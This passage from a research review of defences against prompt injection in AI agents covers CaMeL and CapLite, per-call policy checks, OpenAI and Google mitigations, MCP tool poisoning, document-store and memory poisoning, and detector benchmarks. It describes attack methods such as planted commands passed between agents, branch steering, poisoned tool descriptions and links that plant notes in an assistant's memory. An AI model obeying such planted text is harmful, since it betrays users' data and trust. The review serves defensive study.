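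In the example, separating the models protects the *control flow*, meaning which actions the agent takes and in what order. The labels and policies protect the *data flow*, meaning which values go into those actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the labels record both a value's sources and who may read it. If the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a contract, a policy could have blocked the action unless Bob was allowed to read the contract. Each policy is a small Python function that checks the proposed call and its labels, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

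CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so a long task may fail at its last step after much wasted work. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, examines the whole program before anything runs. It turns the program into a map of possible states and searches every route for one that breaks a rule. For a security team whose agent can cut a computer off from the network, one rule might be

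*Always*(*isolated*(*host*) ⇒ *approved*(*host*)),

meaning that in every state, an isolated computer must have approval. If a route breaks the rule, the checker returns that route and the planning model tries to repair the program.

### Security gained and tasks lost

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of them small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters). They also tested their own lighter design, CapLite.

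| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agents completed less than half as many ordinary tasks and used over three times as many tokens. One reason is that small models often cannot write a working program. The final program from one of them, Granite 4.2 8B, was unusable in 68% of runs. *AgentSys* (2026) similarly reports that, on the same benchmark, no attacks on CaMeL succeeded and 29.97% of ordinary tasks were completed.

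CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five commercial models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the additional failures happened because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for this.

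On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, even without data policies. Nearly all of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, CaMeL therefore had substantial drawbacks for the strongest models and hardly any benefit.

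CaMeL may still be useful to developers with well-trained models. AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's perfect score as evidence of immunity to stronger ones. CaMeL's protection of the control flow does not depend on how an attack is worded, so it should also hold against attacks that nobody has tried. These developers have to decide whether that assurance is worth completing fewer tasks.

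### Where the guarantee has gaps

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. All the attacks that still succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests crossed from one agent to another. The main agent kept a planted command away from its own planning model but included it in a message to a second agent, which treated the message as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. No attack then succeeded, and the average completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

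The interpreter can also have faults. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of how information moves through agents, found flaws in CaMeL's defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that the interpreter can miss some indirect links, so a value that depends on untrusted data keeps its "trusted" label. Because the interpreter is ordinary code, engineers can find and repair such faults more easily than they can correct a language model's tendency to follow instructions.

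Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen pose a more basic difficulty, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this protection.

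An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan but may influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the plan includes closing a cookie notice, for example, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like one. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. CaMeL's data policies offer little help here, because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

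### CapLite's cheaper design

In CapLite, the model first lists up to ten tool calls instead of writing a program. At this stage it sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so it leaves blanks for anything it needs to look up. After that, nothing can add an action that changes something, such as a payment or an email. The model can still make up to ten lookups, choosing each based on what it has read so far, including untrusted text. The software refuses any lookup to a destination, such as a web address, that is not in the user's request.

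Ordinary code then checks every value that determines whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or an account. If *q* is the user's request and *G*(*q*) the set of values stated in it, the code allows a value *v* only if

*v* ∈ *G*(*q*)

or the user has confirmed it. If the bakery's manager asks the assistant to send an order to a particular address, planted text cannot redirect the order. But if the manager writes only "send it to our accountant", the assistant has to find the address elsewhere and ask the manager to confirm it. Xu and colleagues counted every such question as a failed task, which explains 8 to 12% of the failures.

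CapLite uses 18% of CaMeL's tokens, and fewer than an agent with no defence. But its completion rate is less than half that of the undefended agents, mostly because small models plan badly. In 43% of its failures on ordinary tasks, the plan left out a necessary action. Unlike CaMeL's programs, CapLite's plans also cannot repeat a step for each item in a list or change depending on what the agent finds. On the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which writes CaMeL's programs reliably, CaMeL completed 13.5 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite. CapLite's advantage may therefore disappear with larger models, which Xu and colleagues mostly did not test.

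### Checking each tool call

A developer can also let the agent plan as usual and check each tool call just before it runs. *LivePI* (2026) describes a policy layer that applies fixed rules based on the tool and its arguments, the estimated cost, any detector warnings, and whether untrusted text has entered the session. At the recruitment firm, a rule might block all email to outside addresses once the assistant has opened a CV.

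These checks can be fast. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that an AgentDojo task took an average of 6.3 seconds without its checks, 10.3 seconds with them, and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL.

How well such limits work depends heavily on who writes the rules. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, in which the agent's own model wrote a policy for each request and updated it during the task. These policies let through 676 attacks, and some succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. They also blocked legitimate work, cutting the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.4% to 43.8%. Fixed rules avoid this problem, but a person has to write and update them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is still nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

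A check also achieves little if the agent can change the request afterwards. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails an invoice to a manager for sign-off. The agent receives a short summary of the invoice and a reference number, while a separate store keeps the full document. When the agent proposes to send the invoice, a policy engine approves that exact request, including the recipient and the version of the document. Only a separate program, the executor, can send email. It computes a code from all the details of the request it receives and compares it with the code in the approval. If the agent has changed the recipient, the codes differ and the executor refuses to send the email.

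With GPT-4o mini as the agent, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 0.64%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. This loss was much smaller than CaMeL's in the tests on small models, though the two results come from different models and test set-ups. Ma and Schmid do not claim that their policies allow only actions the user wanted.

### OpenAI's sources and sinks

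OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and training won't prevent every mistake, so the employer also caps how much a worker can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would work under and building those into the software.

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis to decide where controls belong. A *source* is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a developer can block it at the sink even if the source has already misled the model.

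An agent can leak information just by opening a link, because the web address can contain data that the site's owner can read in the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that loading an image can have the same effect without the user noticing. Allowing only trusted sites does not fully prevent this, because many reputable sites automatically redirect visitors to other sites. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people might learn to click through them.

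OpenAI's Safe Url check looks at the exact address rather than the site's reputation. A separate program with no access to users' conversations builds an index of public web addresses. The agent can automatically open any address in the index, because an address that is already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For other addresses, the software has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

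Safe Url doesn't need to recognise an attack, so it can work however persuasive the planted text was. It guards only against leaks through the web address, and OpenAI notes that the page itself may still be misleading. According to OpenAI, the model refuses most attempts to extract information from ChatGPT, and Safe Url is meant to stop the rest.

### Google's layers in Workspace

Google combines all these approaches in Workspace, its suite of office applications, where the assistant Gemini reads users' mail and documents. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that controls when Gemini must ask the user for confirmation, how it sanitises URLs, and which tools it may use in sequence. Google supplements this engine with machine-learning detectors, further defences based on language models, and training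 that teaches Gemini to ignore planted commands.

The fixed rules can be updated quickly. When Google learns of a new attack, its engineers can change a setting in the policy engine well before they could retrain a detector or a model. They then generate variants of the attack to train the defences that take longer to update. Google tests each change by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and off. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer contributes.

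### Asking the user

CaMeL, CapLite, Safe Url and Workspace all ask the user in some doubtful cases. Protection in those cases depends on whether the user reads the question and can judge the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive actions, but they warn that people without technical knowledge may not understand the commands they are approving, and that checking an email is harder by voice than on a screen. They also note that even an attentive user can miss information concealed in an ordinary-looking message.

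Tiredness makes this worse. Willison describes users who have seen so many requests that they approve everything, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests from the company's programming agent. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

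Anthropic published these results to support replacing most such requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence that repeated requests are a poor safeguard. The automatic check is a classifier, so it can be wrong in the same ways as other detectors.

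Asking users for approval less often may work better. Claude Code users rejected 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons other than security, but they were evidently reading them. A CaMeL-style system could show the user its complete plan before running anything. It would still need to ask about unfamiliar recipients, because the plan would not reveal a false address that the reading model picks up later.

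### Harm without a forbidden action

These designs restrict what an agent does and where information goes, but they do much less to ensure that its answers are fair. If the bakery's manager asks for a comparison of flour mills, the assistant is supposed to read the mills' pages and write a recommendation. When a planted line on Penrose's page makes the reading model exaggerate the mill's quality, the manager gets bad advice even though the program runs exactly as written, no money moves and no private data leaves. The same happens when the slant comes from a source that contains no command.

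Researchers working on these systems acknowledge the gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among the threats that CaMeL leaves open. CapLite protects neither the final answer nor the text of messages. When Xu and colleagues calculated attack success rates, they excluded 20 of AgentDojo's 949 attack cases because the attacker wanted only to place a sentence in the answer. Their attack success rate of zero therefore does not cover this kind of harm.

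Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that good design can at least contain a planted command. In their shopping example, a separate model reads each product review and can report only fixed points, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and another step combines the reports. A command planted in a review can make that review count as favourable on every point, but the reviewer could have done that by writing a favourable review. The command cannot affect how the system treats other reviews or rival products.

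This reply is convincing for a product with hundreds of reviews, where one more makes little difference. It is weaker for a CV, since a single document determines a candidate's whole score. A planted line could credit the candidate with ten years of experience that the visible text doesn't mention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the passage behind each extracted value, which would let a recruiter catch this if they checked the passage.

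The reply is weakest for free-form summaries. The protection comes from letting the reading model return only a number or a fixed phrase, but users want a summary for the details that such a format leaves out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a compromise in which the planning model writes a template and the reading models fill in only the values. This is safer than a free-form summary, but the recruiter gets only the details the template has fields for.

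The designs also depend on the material they treat as trusted. Xu and colleagues assume that the user's request, the tools and the tools' documentation are genuine. CapLite uses the tool descriptions to work out which tools can change something and which values it must check. If an attacker alters a description, the code may enforce the wrong rule.

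## The case for checking prompts, tools, documents and memory at their source

Most software contains code by many outside authors, whom engineers collectively call a supply chain. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, notes that registries for shared code responded to attacks by making published versions permanent, recording where each came from and warning users about withdrawn ones. Some security researchers want similar rules for whatever an assistant loads repeatedly, because one corrupted item can affect thousands of conversations.

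A detector that screens web pages has to judge each one while the user waits, but a reviewer checking a system prompt at its source can spend an afternoon on text that the software will load all year. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), which covers packages of abilities that agents load from third parties, notes that auditing these packages before admitting them adds no delay when the agent runs. Because a stored item persists, an investigator can also compare it with earlier versions and remove it.

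### System prompts from other people

Many people download system prompts from marketplaces and open-source collections instead of writing their own, and a corrupted prompt reaches everyone who installs it.

Guo and Cai tested corrupted system prompts on five older models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Plain malicious instructions worked on every model and every kind of task, and the effect persisted from one request to the next. Asking the model to reason step by step gave users little protection. In an arithmetic task, it helped only when the user also spelled out the correct steps. Guo and Cai graded the attacks as highly, partly or not effective instead of giving success rates, so their results are better evidence that the attack is possible than of how often it works.

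A tester would soon notice a prompt that spoiled every answer, but could miss one that misleads a model only on chosen questions, such as whom to vote for. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) studies prompts of this second kind. It scores answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they share with the correct answer. On Llama 2 13B, the score on the chosen questions was 96.5 with an ordinary hand-written system prompt and 32.7 with a corrupted one. The test used new rewordings of the questions, so the effect did not depend on exact phrasing.

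However, the model's other answers also got worse. Its score on 1,000 unrelated questions fell from 85.0 to 66.8, which a careful tester would notice. The damage would be harder to notice in Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 70.3 on unrelated questions with no system prompt, 56.7 with the hand-written one and 50.3 with a corrupted one. A tester who compared the two prompts would see a drop of only about six points and might attribute it to clumsy writing. Pham and Le also report that standard text filters were not enough to catch the corrupted prompts.

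A system prompt is easy to inspect because it is a single text that the developer can read in full. The developer can also keep a record of changes and a *hash* of the approved version. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. *A2AS* (2025) describes prompts that carry such hashes, so that software can reject an altered prompt and log the request for investigators.

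Checking the hash of the recruitment firm's system prompt would reveal whether an intruder had rewritten it, but would miss a prompt that was already corrupt when the firm downloaded it, because the text would still match the approved version. To catch that, the firm has to read the downloaded prompt and compare the model's answers with and without it.

### Tool descriptions and the code behind them

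Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called an MCP server sends the agent each tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. The model chooses tools based on this information, without seeing their code.

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The agent's software usually loads all the tool descriptions together, so the instructions can influence an agent that never uses the poisoned tool. The evidence to check is the description as the server sent it and, if the tool is open source, its code.

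Detectors that read only a tool's description have trouble spotting poisoned tools, because an honest description also tells the model what to do. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao tested several of these detectors on 377 poisoned and 126 harmless tools. DataSentinel missed 65 to 75% of the poisoned tools, depending on the version. A general model asked to look for injections caught all of them but also flagged 91% of the harmless tools.

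Their own method, from November 2026, checks a tool's description against its code in two steps. A language model first reads the code, including any helper functions, and summarises what the tool does. It then compares this summary with the description and reports a mismatch if the description calls for anything the code does not support. For example, a description might say that the tool returns the current folder, but that the agent must first write a file somewhere else. The code only looks up the folder, so the extra demand stands out however politely the attacker words it.

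With Qwen3-14B as the checking model, the method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. It missed 16 of the 377 poisoned tools (4.2%) and wrongly flagged 15 of the 126 harmless ones (about 12%). Labeling every tool poisoned would have been 75% accurate on this set, so the error rates are more informative than the accuracy. Results depended heavily on the checking model. Phi-4 flagged 31% of the harmless tools, and the older Vicuna-7B caught only 7 of the 377 poisoned ones.

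The method needs the source code, which many remote servers do not publish. It also approves a harmful tool if the description accurately describes what the tool does. Song and colleagues assumed that the attacker had changed only the description, and did not test attackers who also write code to mislead the checker.

A mismatch between a tool's description and its code often has an innocent cause. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% did not match their descriptions. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code did. Some mismatches were dangerous even without an attacker. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service, and another was described as asking for approval before placing a financial order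 but placed it directly.

If a registry ran such a check on every tool, most alerts would therefore probably result from carelessness. They would still be useful, since an agent can leak a file through a badly documented tool as easily as through a malicious one. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries refuse to publish tools whose descriptions clearly don't match their code, and that developers update descriptions whenever they change the code.

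Openly poisoned descriptions seem rare. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers listed in the official MCP registry and found none, though the scanner matched known patterns and would miss disguised instructions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six cases among suspicious descriptions in another registry, mcp.so.

### Document stores

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted only five texts per chosen question in a document store of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. A large store offers little protection, because the planted texts only have to outrank the few passages closest to the question.

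The attacker still needs a way to get text into the store, and some website chatbots provide one. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins in use on more than 10,000 websites. Fifteen can fill a document store by copying web pages, and they do not separate the site owner's text from text that visitors have posted, so a stranger can add to the store by posting a comment. In a random sample of online shops, 13% had already exposed their chatbots to text from outsiders.

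A provenance record lists where each passage came from, who wrote it, and who added it to the document store and when. With this information, a shop can keep customers' comments out of the document store, or let the chatbot use them only to answer questions about customers' opinions.

The record also helps after something has gone wrong, provided the software logs which passages it used for each answer. Suppose the bakery saved the slanted buyer's guide in its data store and later finds three bad recommendations. An investigator can list the passages that all three used and look up their sources. If the guide is among them, the investigator can remove it, check everything else from the same publisher and find the other answers that relied on it. Without the log, someone would have to search the whole data store for the guide, which contains no command to look for.

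Provenance shows where a text came from but not whether it is fair. If the bakery trusts the guide's publisher, an unfair guide will enter the document store with nothing suspicious in its provenance record.

### Memory and Microsoft's study of real attempts

Most major assistants let a web link open a conversation with a request already filled in. A company can use this to put a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog. The button's link fills in a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The user gets a summary, and the assistant may save the note about the company.

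Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". For a February 2026 study, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts only asked the assistant to treat a site as a source worth citing, while the most aggressive tried to save whole passages of marketing copy in its memory. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools for making such buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

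The links themselves contain the evidence, so investigators can search for ones that lead to an assistant and include a request with words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". Microsoft published searches to run on emails, Teams messages and records of the links that users clicked. The click records are especially useful because they identify people whose assistants may have saved a false note. The searches miss requests worded in other ways, and the study's email data did not cover buttons that people found while browsing.

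Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved a note or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

Users can check saved memories themselves, since most assistants have a settings page that lists them and lets users delete entries they don't recognise. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can also switch memory off. Microsoft advises people to hover over a link before clicking it, since the full request is visible in the address. It also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may help, but a poisoned assistant could cite the site it was told to trust.

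Deleting one entry may not be enough. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one text in something an agent read during its first task. They then gave the agent further tasks, each in a new session, and followed the text through five memory systems. The agent was GPT-5.6 Luna, and each of the 93 runs had 3 to 35 tasks.

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later sessions that loaded it | Of those, sessions that loaded a copy | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one such task |
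|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 40% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 18% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 23% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 22% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 38% | 20% | 39% |

Text counts as stored here even if the system kept only part of it or reworded it. Graphiti stored it nearly every time but loaded it much less often, apparently because it retrieves short facts instead of whole records. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because it extracts facts from each session and discards the rest.

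When an agent acted on planted text, the memory system could save the instruction again in a new entry recording what had happened. In 18 to 40% of the sessions that loaded planted text, at least some of it came from such a copy. Deleting only the original entry would have left these copies in place.

An assistant that already has a lot in its memory seems less vulnerable. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory before the attack, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

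### When an approved tool changes

Critics of vetting object that it covers an item only as it was when checked. A trusted tool that turns harmful after approval is called a *rug pull*. *MCP-38* (2026) lists several forms, including a new description, altered code and a connection redirected to the attacker's server.

Ordinary changes are so common that a harmful one is hard to spot. Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's census with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change altered the meaning or destination while every identifier stayed the same. Kraishan also found 370 servers that kept their names but moved a connection to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry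 does not record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to see how a tool's description has changed.

The usual remedy is *pinning*: the software stores a hash of what the user approved and asks for approval again if the hash changes. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends storing a hash of each tool's description and input list when the tool first loads, comparing it on later loads, and scanning the text for suspicious instructions. These checks don't require a language model and add negligible delay.

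Users bear most of the burden, because every harmless update can trigger another request for approval. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) counted these requests across 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and proposed requesting approval only when a tool starts to accept something it did not accept before. In one real case, a tool for running commands gained an input that lets the agent choose the command interpreter. Existing calls to the tool still worked, so a compatibility check would not have flagged the change, but a safety rule written for one interpreter might no longer apply.

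| When the software asks again | Requests for approval | Notices a changed description |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to inputs or description | 2,004 | Yes |
| Any change to inputs | 1,197 | No |
| Inputs accept something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | No |
| Old requests might stop working | 617 | No |

The strictest rule produces about three and a half approval requests per update, compared with about one for SchemaCaps. Since users approve almost everything after enough requests, having fewer could improve security as well as convenience. But SchemaCaps makes fewer requests partly because it ignores the tool's description, which is where tool poisoning occurs. A developer who adopts it needs a separate check on descriptions, perhaps an automatic one that involves the user only when the new text looks suspicious. Current products may do even less. Among eight clients and scanners, Ameur and colleagues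 found none that asked for new approval when a tool's inputs widened, although they could not determine this for two of them.

Registry auditors also have to choose what to recheck. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days and tested whether auditors could focus on the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and the whole registry periodically. The study covers the short summaries that servers publish in the registry, not the tool descriptions that models read.

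A tool can also change its behaviour while its definition stays the same, so pinning the definition cannot reveal the change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes that the operator sign a wider record covering the tool's description, program and settings, and the outside services it relies on. A change to any of these creates a new version. This works only for changes that the operator has listed and can observe.

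### Repeated tests and rare effects

Another way to catch a hidden change is to keep using the tool and compare the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, store a tool's responses to a set of test requests when someone first approves it. Later, the software secretly picks *m* of those requests at random, sends them again and calculates

*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₘ) / *m*,

where each *d* runs from 0 for a response that matches the stored one to 1 for a completely different one. The software first removes details that change harmlessly, such as timestamps. If *D* is above a threshold, it refuses to use the tool.

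Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses even though their versions were pinned. Pinning a version therefore does not guarantee the same behaviour, though the changes were not necessarily attacks. In an experiment with altered tools, corrupted responses reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without the check of responses to stored requests, and in 9 with it. The check always passed two of the altered tools because none of the stored requests triggered the altered behaviour. It would also pass a tool that gave the right response while secretly sending the data elsewhere.

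The same weakness affects tests of system prompts that mislead only on chosen questions. The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also gives the tester's chance of triggering the effect, though the tester must still recognise the wrong answer. If one question in 1,000 triggers it, a test of 100 random questions has about a 10% chance of including such a question, and the tester needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance.

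Testers can improve these odds by asking about subjects that someone would profit from influencing. The bakery could test comparisons between its suppliers, and a news service could test questions about elections. Repeating each question in different words also helps, because the effect in Pham and Le's experiments survived rewording. Testers still have to guess the attacker's aim, so they may miss an unusual one.

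### Letting memories expire

Pinning does not suit memory, because an assistant is supposed to update its memory as it works. Microsoft advises users to consider clearing memory periodically if they have clicked questionable links. Software could also automatically delete each entry after a set time unless the user confirms it. The user would lose some useful entries, but this would limit how long a false one could influence answers.

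Waiting for a planted false note to lose its influence is less reliable. In runs of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues found that its effect declined over time in four of the five memory systems. In the fifth, Letta, the note affected about 15% of tasks throughout, probably because Letta supplies part of its memory in every session.

An expiry rule would work better if each entry recorded its source. The bakery's assistant could then keep notes from the manager for a year and notes from web pages for a week. Copies would have to keep the original's source and date, because otherwise the assistant could renew a false note each time it used the note. Yang and colleagues leave tests of memory defences to future work, so their experiments do not show how much expiry would help.

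## Do good test scores mean protection in use?

Supporters of all four approaches cite test results, many from a single benchmark, AgentDojo. They disagree about how well such results carry over to new settings and to attackers who adapt. This question matters most for screening and training, because detectors and models learn from examples and may do worse on text unlike those examples. A rule that blocks outgoing mail works the same way regardless of the text, though someone still has to choose the right rule.

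### Three benchmarks and how they score

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. They wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, that take up to 18 tool calls each. They paired these tasks with attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, to make 629 attack cases. They planted the attack text where a stranger could plausibly write, for example in the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of attack cases at over 900.

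AgentDojo uses ordinary code to inspect the simulated mailbox or bank account after the agent finishes. It reports how often the agent completes its task without an attack, how often it does so under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's goal is met. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a planted command might hijack it too. They intended researchers to keep adding attacks tailored to each new defence, since a defence can easily stop any one fixed attack.

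*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark that tests single replies instead of agents. The model answers questions about emails, web pages, tables or code, or summarises an article, with an instruction planted at the start, middle or end of the material. Half of the 250 planted instructions are for training defences and half are for testing them. Some ask for an unrelated task and others try to change how the model answers the user's question, whereas AgentDojo's attacks all aim at actions. BIPIA's score is the attack success rate, with fixed rules and a language model used to judge whether attacks succeeded.

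*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents without attacking them. The agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database exactly as a correct agent would and gives the customer the necessary information. The benchmark also measures how often an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task eight times out of eight was about 25%.

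### Fifteen detectors inside an agent

In October 2026, Liu tested whether a detector's benchmark score predicts how well it screens an agent's tool outputs. To collect outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls that AgentDojo and τ-bench supply for each task, without a language model or an attack, and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

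Liu then planted attacks in AgentDojo's simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long lines when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output with one type of attack as harmless. For τ-bench, Liu added attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write.

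To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the set, then measured the share of injected texts it caught. The last three columns below show those detection rates. The two columns before them show results on AgentDojo's harmless outputs at each detector's default setting. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's outputs.

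| Detector | Year | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 2026 | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2025 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
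| Qualifire Sentinel | 2025 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant | 2024 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 2023 | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2025 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
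| ProtectAI v2-small | 2024 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 2023 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose its detector by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the injections there but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. In one task, it gave a score of 1.00 to "Password updated.", a tool's confirmation of a password change. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks but caught only 37.7% of the injections on BIPIA.

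The detectors' ranking on BIPIA did not predict their ranking on AgentDojo. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.01. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28, which could be chance with only fifteen detectors. False alarm rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. But false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on tool outputs. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs.

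### What the detectors had learned from

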